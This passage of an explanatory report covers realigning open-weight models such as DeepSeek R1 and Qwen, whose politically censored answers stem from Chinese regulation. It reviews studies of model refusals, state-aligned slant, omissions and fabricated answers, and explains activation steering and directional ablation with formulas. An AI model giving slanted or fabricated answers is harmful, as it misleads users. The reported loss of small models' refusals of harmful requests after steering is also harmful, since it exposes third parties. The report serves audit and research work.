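# Changing the values of open-weight AI models after release: what it costs and who can pay

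## How values get into an open-weight model and what can be changed later

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that anyone may download, run and modify. Downloaded copies often avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. *R1dacted* (2025) describes how R1, on Chinese political topics, skips the written reasoning that normally precedes its answers and then either declines to answer or gives a stock reply favourable to China. The American search company Perplexity trained R1 further and published the result as R1 1776. eWeek reported that this version discusses the massacre. eWeek also compared the two models on a financial question involving Taiwan. The original avoided any forecast and restated China's claim to the island, while Perplexity's version analysed the risks, including Chinese retaliation against firms like Nvidia.

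R1 is an open-weight model and the starting model from which R1 1776 is derived. Realignment means changing the values that a released model expresses, whether an outsider or the original developer does it. "Values" here means regularities in a model's outputs when a question calls for judgement, and implies nothing about beliefs. Perplexity could afford to realign R1. Whether a newspaper or a small country's government could afford realignment depends on what has to change, which depends on how the values got into the model.

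### What a download contains

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion of them, about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and they include no list of forbidden topics that a user could find and delete. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that R1's licence permits modification and redistribution, whereas the licence for V3, released a month earlier, restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually get the weights without the examples used to train them.

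Training sets the weights in two phases. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word fragment that comes next. The penalty for each fragment is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct one. The model learns grammar, facts and much of its skill in this phase.

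Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with the answers it wants and trains the model to reduce the same penalty on those answers. In preference optimisation, the developer supplies a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. Some developers first write a constitution, a statement of the values the model should show, and have a model use it to produce and judge the training examples.

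Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that pre-training and post-training adjust the same weights, and that the pre-training text already has its own norms and gaps, so the model has no neutral core under a thin layer of post-training.

### Filters stay behind, weights do not

Some of the refusals people saw in DeepSeek's app came from a filter in the company's hosted service, not from the downloadable model. The filter is separate software that checks questions and replies and can block either. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) ran into it while testing models on company reports. Its questions about the state-owned distiller Kweichow Moutai were about topics such as revenue growth, but the annual report supplied with them quoted a speech by Xi Jinping. DeepSeek's service returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for the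 same five questions with each of three DeepSeek models.

That filter doesn't apply to anyone who downloads the weights. Customers of inference providers, companies that run models on their own hardware and sell access to them, also avoid it, though a provider may add its own filter. A refusal count therefore depends on both the model and how it is accessed. In the same tests, Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, refused none of the questions sent through an intermediary, but the developer's own service might still have refused some.

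The values that remain after a model is downloaded are in its weights, and researchers have found traces of them there. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government. A feature is a recurring pattern in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a text.

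Early press tests complicated this picture. The small "R1" that Fortune (2025) ran on a laptop was a distilled model: DeepSeek had trained a smaller Qwen or Llama model, the student, on material from R1. It answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, which made the censorship seem to be applied mostly online. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, also found that a large Llama-based student produced far fewer falsehoods than R1 itself, and they suspect this is because the underlying Llama model was uncensored. However, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which R1's censorship did pass to distilled models. The choice of student model probably matters a good deal.

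### Refusals, slants and omissions

Refusals are easier to notice than slanted framing or omissions. A slanted answer favours one side's account, and an omission misleads by leaving out a relevant fact. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models and give an example of slant and omission in the same answer. When asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet according to law.

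They also found fabrication. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell from the outside whether such a reply comes from suppression or ignorance, which need different repairs. The less visible forms also take more work to find, since keywords catch most refusals, but only a reader who knows the subject will notice when an answer leaves out the Great Firewall.

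### When the values arrive

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' values changed during post-training by saving copies throughout. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o label every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They used the average probabilities of the three labels to represent a model's value on a topic, and measured drift as the difference in those averages between two copies.

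Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in the models' values, and it did so early. Two datasets, neither assembled to teach a view on immigration, had different effects on how a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions about it. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised the model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of practical tasks, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

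Preference optimisation on two popular datasets changed the model's stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal. That description fits DPO, which caused no shift above 0.13 on the three topics they tabulate, better than it fits a rival algorithm, which raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the small drift to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers differ in style or tone but rarely in stance. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. On these pairs, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 when support was the preferred stance and already common. When they rewarded opposition, which the model seldom expressed, it moved only part of the way towards opposition. The second result is more relevant to realignment, which mostly runs against the model's existing tendency.

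Evidence from Olmo 3, an American model whose developer published every training stage, matches the earlier finding on supervised fine-tuning but not on the rest. Researchers tested its 7-billion-parameter version in 2026 with questions that each forced a choice between two of 265 values. They found large changes during both DPO and the final round of supervised fine-tuning, and very small ones during the reinforcement learning that followed. Fine-tuning made the model more cautious, and DPO then reversed much of that. The two findings are compatible if Olmo's preference pairs contrasted compliance with caution, as the direction of the change suggests. Many of the 265 values also rose and fell with the model's general readiness to refuse, so part of the measured change may be one change counted many times.

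Neither study establishes how much of a model's values comes from pre-training, which Bhatia and colleagues deliberately leave out. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *State media control influences large language models* that pre-training contributes. In a widely used open training set, they matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents (1.64 per cent of the total) to news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. They then continued the pre-training of Llama 2, an American model trained on little Chinese text, using scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time.

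### Why a suppressed fact is cheaper than a missing one

When post-training has made a model unlikely to state a fact it learned earlier, realignment has to change which of several available answers the model gives. But if the fact was never in the training text, whoever realigns the model has to teach it the fact and the related background, and a few thousand examples will not make up for a large body of missing text.

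Casademunt and colleagues offer the best evidence that much of the Chinese case is of the first kind. They wrote 90 questions that Qwen3 tends to refuse, deflect or answer falsely, and checked its answers against more than 1,500 established facts. When asked repeatedly, Qwen3 sometimes gave the correct account. Further training on honesty examples unrelated to the sensitive topics also made its answers more truthful, which is hard to explain unless the model already contained the facts. No method they tried removed the falsehoods entirely. They favoured questions that Qwen3 sometimes gets right, so the result is little guide to facts it never learned.

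Pre-training data certainly has gaps. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have kept reports of protests largely out of the Chinese-language internet, and so out of the text that developers collect. A slant from pre-training is an intermediate case. The Llama 2 experiment shows that a modest amount of text can introduce a slant, but not that the same amount would remove one that a model absorbed across a whole training run.

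### Why Chinese developers build in political limits

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require these limits. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans, among other things, content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 2, the Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that never reaches that public, so they do not oblige a company to censor weights meant only for foreigners. But if a company releases abroad the same model it offers in China, the foreign release has the same limits.

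The Chinese government relies on companies to police their own services and checks that they do. Services able to sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. CEIAS, a think tank, counted 611 registered generative services by November 2025. Pan and Xu describe audits in which officials tested how models handle politically sensitive queries, and companies risked fines or closure.

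The technical rules cover the model's training and unfiltered output, so providers can't comply just by putting a filter in front of the model, which would be the simplest method. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, providers must drop any data source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter the rest before training. The standard suggests fine-tuning on safety examples and requires at least 90 per cent of sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks, counting only the model's own text before any other processing. Providers must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, which gives them a reason to prefer an approved answer to a refusal. R1 is older than the standard, but the standard's drafters worked from a technical document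 of February 2024. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts amid such fast competition.

It is unclear how much of the models' behaviour comes from these rules. In Pan and Xu's tests, the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on less sensitive topics and was much larger than the gap between Chinese and English prompts to the same model, so Chinese training text alone does not explain it. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested from before August 2023, refused far less than its successors. However, that is a single model, and Pan and Xu say their design cannot establish cause.

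American and European developers make the same kind of choices under different pressures. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged a change that had steered its chatbot Grok towards one political topic, and that Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people after complaints about historical inaccuracy. Values also pass from one developer's models to another's without any announcement. The neutrality that Llama learned from WildChat, for example, probably came from GPT-3.5. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The models clustered in a narrow region at the edge of the human range, and most were further from the country they matched best than any two countries are from each other. Survey answers are a rough guide to behaviour, but an adopter in Nairobi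 or Warsaw has no neutral model to choose.

### Ways to intervene, and the bill

Zhang and colleagues found that an instruction in the prompt is enough to shift some values. Values that resist prompting require work on the model itself. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. Directional ablation, often called abliteration, edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along one chosen direction in its activations. Further training continues post-training with new examples. It can update all the weights or use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and needs much less memory.

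Each method needs compute, usually counted in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), but R1 1776 also required spending on expertise, data and testing. Before training, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 sensitive topics and assembled prompts that triggered the censorship. It then checked the edited model with a multilingual test of more than 1,000 examples, using both human annotators and model judges, and retested the model's mathematics and reasoning. A careful buyer would also measure the KL divergence, which is how much the edited model's output probabilities differ from the original's on ordinary text.

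Upkeep is the easiest cost to forget. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, less than a year after R1, and by July 2026 *InfoOps Bench* (2026) was testing V4 Flash, which complied with 96 per cent of requests on harmless claims but 18 per cent on factually grounded claims critical of China. Perplexity's changes to R1 do not carry over to V4 Flash, so an adopter who wants the newer model has to pay for much of the work again.

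## Choosing the target values and measuring the starting model

Before paying for any of these methods, an adopter has to decide how the model should answer contested questions. Suppose a model declines to answer whether Taiwan is a country. A realigned version could give Taipei's position, Beijing's position, both with the legal background, or a short statement that governments disagree. Whichever training method is used, someone has to choose among these answers, write the choice down in a form that annotators can apply, and repeat this for each contested subject that matters to the adopter. This is the first cost of realignment, and most of it is for expert time rather than computing.

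### Three kinds of target

The simplest target is for the model to answer questions it used to refuse. The adopter needs prompts that trigger refusals and a way to recognise a refusal, but doesn't have to define a good answer. But a false answer also meets this target. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) edited Alibaba's Qwen3-8B until it stopped refusing questions about Tiananmen, and the edited model wrote about Pearl Harbor instead.

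A balanced account is a stricter target, and people define balance differently. Under one definition, a model should treat a question about China as it treats a comparable question about another country. Frank wrote 32 pairs of prompts on this principle, matching Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings in Ohio, and Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, changed only the setting of each request, to China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the setting was China. Such tests detect unequal treatment without anyone having to decide the right answer, but a model that was evasive about every country would pass them.

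Under another definition, an answer is balanced if readers who hold different views find their own view represented in it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, 2025) automates a test of this kind, and the test's rankings correlate at 0.88 with human judgements. An adopter using the test still has to decide whose views count, including whether to count those of people who deny a documented event.

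A written constitution can cover subjects that nobody listed in advance, and it gives annotators and model judges the same text to work from. But its general principles still need interpretation. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that set the principles in developers' written specifications against each other. They found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications. Whoever labels the training examples has to resolve any that come up.

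### The Public AI Constitution

Fourteen authors published the Public AI Constitution in August 2026. It sets out the values a model should reflect, the reasons for them, and a standard for judging the model's outputs. The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab, a partnership between the news and information company and Imperial College London, lists it on its *Publications* page as the alignment target for two series of models, Snowdon and Thomson. The lab's partners derived both series from Alibaba's Qwen.

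It is based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and requires a model to be broadly safe, broadly ethical and unbiased between sides, to follow the guidelines that apply to it, and to give its users real help. Safety and ethics take precedence, so a model shouldn't compromise them to follow an organisation's guidelines or help a user. Snowdon's model card, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, adds that all five values should hold together, so precedence matters only when they conflict.

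According to Silverman, in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, experts from several countries devised the Declaration to reflect universal values. Anthropic had already drawn on it, and on Apple's terms of service, for the principles it published for its model Claude in 2023, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* recommends that company constitutions engage more explicitly with human rights principles if companies present them as governance documents. The Declaration gives clear guidance on some of the subjects that Chinese models avoid, such as arbitrary detention and freedom of expression, but none on which government has the better claim to Taiwan. On that question, the requirement of impartiality has to guide the model's answers.

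The Constitution affects the model through training examples, as Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thomson*. Subject experts put questions to an early version of the model and corrected or rewrote its answers, using the Constitution as a guide. They checked each revision against the text and used it as the preferred answer in a training pair, with the model's original as the rejected one. Three open models also rewrote answers in line with the Constitution to provide more pairs. A model judge, using criteria drawn from the Constitution, discarded revisions that were out of date, refused to answer or deflected the question. The result depends on how the experts and the judge applied the Constitution. Chen and colleagues call alignment to it an aspiration and do not claim complete adherence.

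Snowdon's makers still needed a list of specific topics, alongside the Constitution's general text, to locate the behaviour they wanted to remove. They had experts compile 866 topics in Chinese politics, society and international relations, grouped into about 30 thematic sections, and expanded these into 3,934 sensitive training prompts and an equal number of neutral ones. For R1 1776, Perplexity's experts had identified about 300 topics. The Constitution applies to every country, but an adopter worried about, for example, an American model's treatment of Latin America would have to compile its own list of topics.

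### The dispute over neutral targets

An obvious objection to realignment is that it replaces one party's values with another's. A declaration of human rights is a moral and political commitment, though a widely shared one, and here a group of experts chose it without a vote. Adopters also cannot always choose the values freely. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes a broad effort by the American federal government to dictate the values of widely used models through executive orders, procurement rules and other means.

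Asking the public makes the choice of values more legitimate but not neutral. In 2023 Anthropic polled about 1,000 Americans on the rules an AI model should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, from which Anthropic's staff produced 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023). Participants largely agreed on most statements, but the software still identified two separate opinion groups. Only about half of these principles overlapped with the 58 that Anthropic's staff had written, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). Anthropic then applied each set to a small version of Claude. Both versions were around 85 per cent accurate, so an ordinary test of ability would hardly have distinguished them, but the one with the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories. The sample was also entirely American, and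 Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, still consider it unclear how to settle a constitution fairly with wide participation.

Snowdon's makers reply that anyone can read their standard, and that people can contest and revise it "independently of the weights". Chen and colleagues contrast this with proprietary value systems, which a company may change as it likes, and note that the Constitution's terms allow free use and modification. The reply concedes that the standard contains particular values and offers a way to dispute them. This is a good answer to the problem faced by R1's users, who had to infer the model's limits from its behaviour. But an adopter who rejects a clause has to pay for new examples and training to change the model as well as the text, so in practice only those with a budget can act on their disagreement.

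The objection also applies more to some subjects than others. Soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and correcting a model that denies this requires sources, not a neutral standpoint. But whether Taiwan should be independent is a dispute about values, and any answer, including a refusal to take sides, reflects somebody's decision. An adopter can reduce the problem by separating factual questions from value questions before writing targets for either.

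### Counting refusals, and what the count leaves out

After choosing a target, the adopter has to measure how far the starting model is from it. The best-known baseline is Pan and Xu's study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. They tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (two versions of Llama 2 and three of OpenAI's GPT models). They drew their 145 questions from events that China's government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Thirty of the questions covered less sensitive topics, as a check. Pan and Xu put each question to each model in 100 separate conversations where they could, and identified refusals using a list of phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot" and a length limit of 100 characters. This method agreed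 with human and model raters more than 90 per cent of the time.

With Chinese prompts, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The highest refusal rate among the American models was 2.8 per cent, for a Llama variant marketed as "uncensored". The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. BaiChuan's averaged 172 characters. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English.

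The results on accuracy are less clear-cut. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek failed this test in about 22 per cent of its answers, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed in 8.3 per cent, within the GPT models' range of 6 to 10 per cent. Some of the failed answers disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. The test can miss slant, since an answer that reported Gao Yu's arrest and then justified it would pass.

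Their questions, which date from June 2023, also don't cover everything an adopter would run into. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, which a list of political topics would not have caught. The reason may be a nearby rock inscription that praises Mao Zedong.

### When the refusals stop

Newer models can refuse less often than older ones and still be further from the target values. Frank tested nine small open-weight models from five developers. The test included 16 prompts in Chinese on subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, all worded in an accusatory or provocative way. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer for slant, from 1 for a neutral account to 5 for party talking points that deny established facts. Every model averaged about 1 on the matched Western subjects. Frank's results for four Qwen models on the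 Chinese prompts were as follows.

| Model | Released | Refusals out of 16 | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

By the slant scores, all 16 of Qwen3.5-9B's answers to these prompts need replacing. For each one, a subject expert has to identify what is wrong or missing and write a better answer. An adopter who budgets for realignment by counting refusals would miss this work, because they would plan for four new answers for Qwen3-8B and none for Qwen3.5-9B. They would also find no training prompts for Qwen3.5-9B if they searched only for refusals.

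Choosing the starting model with the fewest refusals can be a mistake. Human raters coded 128 Chinese-language answers from four of Frank's models, half of them produced after a control edit that did not affect the results. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, refused 12 per cent of the time, but 88 per cent of its answers were accurate and none used the party's framing. Qwen2.5-7B never refused, but it used the party's framing in 94 per cent of its answers and was accurate in only 3 per cent. GLM-4-9B would probably be much cheaper to realign on these subjects.

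The trend across the Qwen releases is based on 16 prompts, one developer and one automated judge, and Frank's other results show how far small samples can mislead. Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than matched Western ones when tested with eight prompts, but the gap fell to 9 points with 32 prompts.

A larger, independent study of models that handle images as well as text supports this. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 21,708 responses from nine open-weight models and scored refusal and state-aligned framing separately. Over four Qwen generations, refusals fell while state-aligned framing rose. Describing the photograph of the man who blocked tanks near Tiananmen Square as "a military parade" would count as state-aligned framing, but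 a list of refusal phrases would not detect it.

Yang and colleagues also found that prompting in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of state-aligned framing, with the effect present in every model. Frank found a similar difference in GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, which answered all 32 sensitive questions in English, including those on Tiananmen, but refused some of them in Chinese. An adopter whose users write in Chinese therefore learns little from an audit in English.

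An adopter has to read the model's answers, because inspecting its activations does not show whether it was trained to censor a topic. Frank trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 ordinary ones using only a model's activations. It was 100 per cent accurate on all nine models. But on Qwen3-8B it was just as accurate at telling food from technology and at reproducing labels Frank had assigned at random. With 4,096 numbers describing each of only 48 prompts, a linear classifier can fit any labelling. Probes trained on five topics and tested on a sixth still averaged 94 to 100 per cent at their best layers, but they did as well on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as on the Chinese models. So a model's activations can distinguish sensitive topics from others whether or not its developer trained it to censor them.

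### How Perspective Bench scores an answer

Imperial College London introduced Perspective Bench in 2026, in its report on the Snowdon models, to measure slant directly. It has 80 prompts on geopolitically contested topics. Five language models judge every answer on six dimensions, including diversity of perspectives, quality of critical analysis and three scales that run from one side to the other. They also assign each answer an overall ideological lean by majority vote. The benchmark converts the distribution of leans over the whole set into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means closer to the target. Before realignment, Qwen3.6-35B scored near the bottom for diversity and critical analysis and near the extreme on all three two-sided scales.

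A majority vote reduces errors that the judges make independently. If each of five judges independently misread 20 per cent of answers, the majority would be wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If all five misread the same answers, it would still be wrong 20 per cent of the time.

Frank's comparison of judges suggests that their errors overlap. On 96 answers from edited models, a human rater found evasion in 16 per cent, Gemini in 45 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Haiku in 32 per cent. The human rated most of the answers that only Gemini called evasive as partly factual or generic filler. A panel that overcounts evasion like this would make a starting model look worse than it is, and the adopter might pay to correct political slant in answers that were merely incomplete.

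Judge models from outside China can't be assumed to be neutral either. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic reported a 94 per cent score for Claude on its own test of even-handedness, but also that Chinese state media has entered training data that developers elsewhere use. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports evidence of censorship bias in every model tested. A panel of such models could miss the slant that the adopter wants to find.

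Researchers usually check model judges against a sample of responses labelled by people. OpenAI checks its scoring rubrics in a similar way, using sample answers that people have already labelled as compliant or not. Yang and colleagues had three human experts label 200 responses, and the labels from their two model judges matched the human majority 89.2 per cent of the time. Both judges' scores showed more state-aligned framing in Chinese models than in others, but the ratio was 1.6 with one judge and 3.2 with the other, so such scores are better for ranking models than for estimating how much work remains.

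The lean score doesn't measure truth, even with human checks on the judges. An answer that gives equal weight to a documented event and its denial may show no lean. The judges can also easily miss omissions, so Snowdon's makers built a second, stricter test to catch them. They derived 1,219 policies on specific issues from the Constitution, wrote 100 adversarial prompts for each, and graded every answer against every clause of its policy. An answer that Perspective Bench's judges would accept as balanced can fail this test for leaving out a required qualification about jurisdiction.

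## Editing a model without retraining it

An adopter who knows how far the starting model is from the target can try to change it without training it on new answers. When a model processes a question it tends to refuse, its activations differ in a fairly consistent way from its activations on questions it answers. An adopter who can estimate this difference can counteract it, either while the model runs or by changing the weights once. Both methods need lists of prompts but no example answers, so the adopter doesn't have to pay experts to write any. But neither method teaches the model what a good answer contains.

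### Activation steering

A language model is a stack of layers. For each word fragment, the model keeps a list of numbers called an activation. Each layer computes an output from the activation and adds that output to it. Steering adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activation at layers the adopter chooses.

To find the vector, a researcher collects one set of prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour and another set that do not. The researcher runs the model on every prompt, records the activation just before the answer begins, and averages the activations within each set. If *μ*₁ is the average for the sensitive prompts and *μ*₂ the average for the others, the steering vector is their difference, scaled to a length of one:

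*v* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖

While the model writes an answer, the software replaces each activation *h* at the chosen layer with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* moves the model away from the behaviour, and a positive one moves it towards it.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the average activation is (4, 3) on refused prompts and (1, −1) on answered ones. The difference is (3, 4), with length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8). A new question about Tiananmen produces the activation (5, 2). Its position along *v* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, close to the refused average (4.8) and far from the answered one (−0.2). With *α* = −5, the activation becomes (2, −2), whose position along *v* is −0.4, so the model will probably treat the question like one it answers. The position at right angles to *v*, which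 may represent the subject of the question, remains 2.8.

But the same push applies to every question. A question about cooking that starts at −0.2 ends up at −5.2, far from both averages. This probably causes many of steering's side effects.

### Steering Qwen3-Next away from political refusals

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), from the company Multiverse Computing, applied the method to Qwen3-Next-80B, an Alibaba model with 80 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers first had to find out which prompts the model refuses. Searching its answers for phrases like "I'm sorry" did not work, because the model often gives a government-approved account instead of declining. So they had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B judge five answers to each prompt, and told it to count such accounts, changes of subject and omissions as refusals.

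Each refusal scores +1 and each real answer −1. A prompt's score is the average over its responses, weighted by how likely the model was to produce each one. Four refusals among five equally likely responses would give 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that score above zero. It therefore includes much of what Frank scored as slant, and cannot be compared with counts based on keywords.

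García-Ferrero and colleagues built vectors from two collections of prompts. The smaller has 579 prompts on sensitive Chinese politics and 562 general questions about China. The larger has 1,497 sensitive prompts and 3,712 others, some of them about programming, mathematics and everyday conversation.

They also refined the difference of averages. A weighted version gives more influence to prompts with clear-cut scores and measures both averages from a neutral midpoint. A "ridge" version shrinks the parts of the difference that already vary a lot among answered prompts. Suppose the first number in the example above has a variance of 9 across the answered prompts and the second has a variance of 1. Dividing the difference (3, 4) by these variances gives about (0.33, 4). The vector now points almost entirely along the second number, where the gap between the sets is large compared with ordinary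 variation.

They tested the vectors on 340 other prompts about Chinese politics, 100 harmful requests from a standard safety test called JailbreakBench, and several tests of ability. The table gives some of the results in per cent, including scores on engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test.

| Model | Edit | Political refusals | Refusals of harmful requests | Engineering score |
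|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | None | 92.35 | 99 | 76.88 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Simple difference, smaller collection | 33.24 | 81 | 72.55 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Weighted ridge, larger collection | 23.82 | 99 | 67.70 |
| 4B reasoning model | None | 81.47 | 98 | 66.77 |
| 4B reasoning model | Weighted ridge, larger collection | 34.71 | 78 | 66.15 |
| 4B standard model | None | 89.12 | 99 | 61.61 |
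| 4B standard model | Weighted ridge, larger collection | 32.65 | 55 | 61.20 |

The best edit of the 80-billion-parameter model removed about three quarters of its political refusals and kept its refusals of harmful requests. It also lowered the model's engineering score by 9 points, though scores in school mathematics and following instructions hardly changed. García-Ferrero and colleagues had considered a remaining refusal rate of 30 to 40 per cent reasonable, because some of the political prompts involve incitement to insurrection or acts with severe legal consequences. The edit left a rate of 23.82 per cent, so it may have removed some refusals that they would have kept.

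More data did not help every version. The simple difference left 58.82 per cent of the political prompts refused on the larger collection, compared with 33.24 per cent on the smaller one. The weighted ridge version did better on the larger collection, and left 47.35 per cent refused on the smaller one. An adopter therefore has to compare several methods. García-Ferrero and colleagues automated part of this comparison. Their software searches for settings that reach a chosen reduction in refusals, then picks those that least change the probabilities of the model's answers in 128 ordinary conversations.

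The results for the two small models, with 4 billion parameters each, are more worrying. Their ability scores held up, but the standard model went from refusing 99 of the 100 harmful requests to refusing 55. García-Ferrero and colleagues believe that a large model represents political and safety refusals separately, while a small one merges them, so weakening one also weakens the other. If they are right, the models poorer adopters can afford to run are also the hardest to edit safely.

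GPT-OSS-20B labelled the prompts used to build the vectors and also scored the results, so anything it tends to miss would be missed at both steps. Many of the test prompts also come from the same collection as the prompts used to build the vectors, so an adopter working on different topics should expect a smaller improvement.

The same vector can add censorship. With a positive *α*, refusals of questions about politics around the world rose from 25 per cent to nearly 50 per cent, with little effect on other questions. Refusals of the political questions reached 72 per cent with a modest rise in refusals of other questions. When García-Ferrero and colleagues aimed for 100 per cent, the model also refused most general questions. The researchers suggest applying the vector only to relevant prompts, which would also leave the cooking question in the example unaffected.

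### Directional ablation

Directional ablation sets an activation's position along *v* to zero instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. The result is *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*, where *v*·*h* is the position along *v*. For example, the activation (5, 2), at position 4.6, becomes (2.24, −1.68). The cooking question's activation, at −0.2, moves by only 0.2, compared with 5 under steering.

An adopter can make this permanent by editing the weights. Each component that adds to the activation multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, *W*. Ablation replaces this matrix with

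*W*′ = *W* − *v*(*vᵀW*)

where *vᵀW* is the part of the component's output that lies along *v*. After the edit, the component can't write anything along *v*, whatever its input. Mathematicians call this a rank-one edit because every row of the correction is a multiple of the same row, so two short lists of numbers are enough to store it. The adopter repeats the edit for each chosen component and saves the model, which then runs exactly as the original did.

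Frank tested ablation on four small models, using the 48 prompts from his probe experiment to find the political direction to remove. Three of the models then gave accurate answers to most questions they had censored. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, invented events in 72 per cent of its answers. Frank concludes that this model stores facts about the censored topics along the same direction as the censorship, so removing the censorship damages the facts. Removing directions for sentiment or formality, or random directions, did not have the same effect as removing the political direction.

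His edits were stronger than the formula suggests. He applied them while the models ran, and on Qwen3-8B he subtracted a value several times as large as the position along *v*, which reverses the position's sign instead of setting it to zero. At the highest strength, the text began to lose coherence. A milder edit might have preserved more of Qwen3-8B's factual knowledge, but the lowest strength he tried left most of the refusals in place.

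Frank also found that a direction from one model has no useful effect on another. Someone who edits Qwen3-8B can reuse the prompts for the next model, but has to find a new direction and test the edit again.

### The edit behind the Snowdon models

Plain ablation leaves no choice about how the weights change once someone has picked *v* and the components to edit. But many other changes remove the same amount, as Chen and colleagues explain in their account of the Snowdon models. They write the change to a weight matrix as

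Δ*W* = *b*(*vᵀW*)

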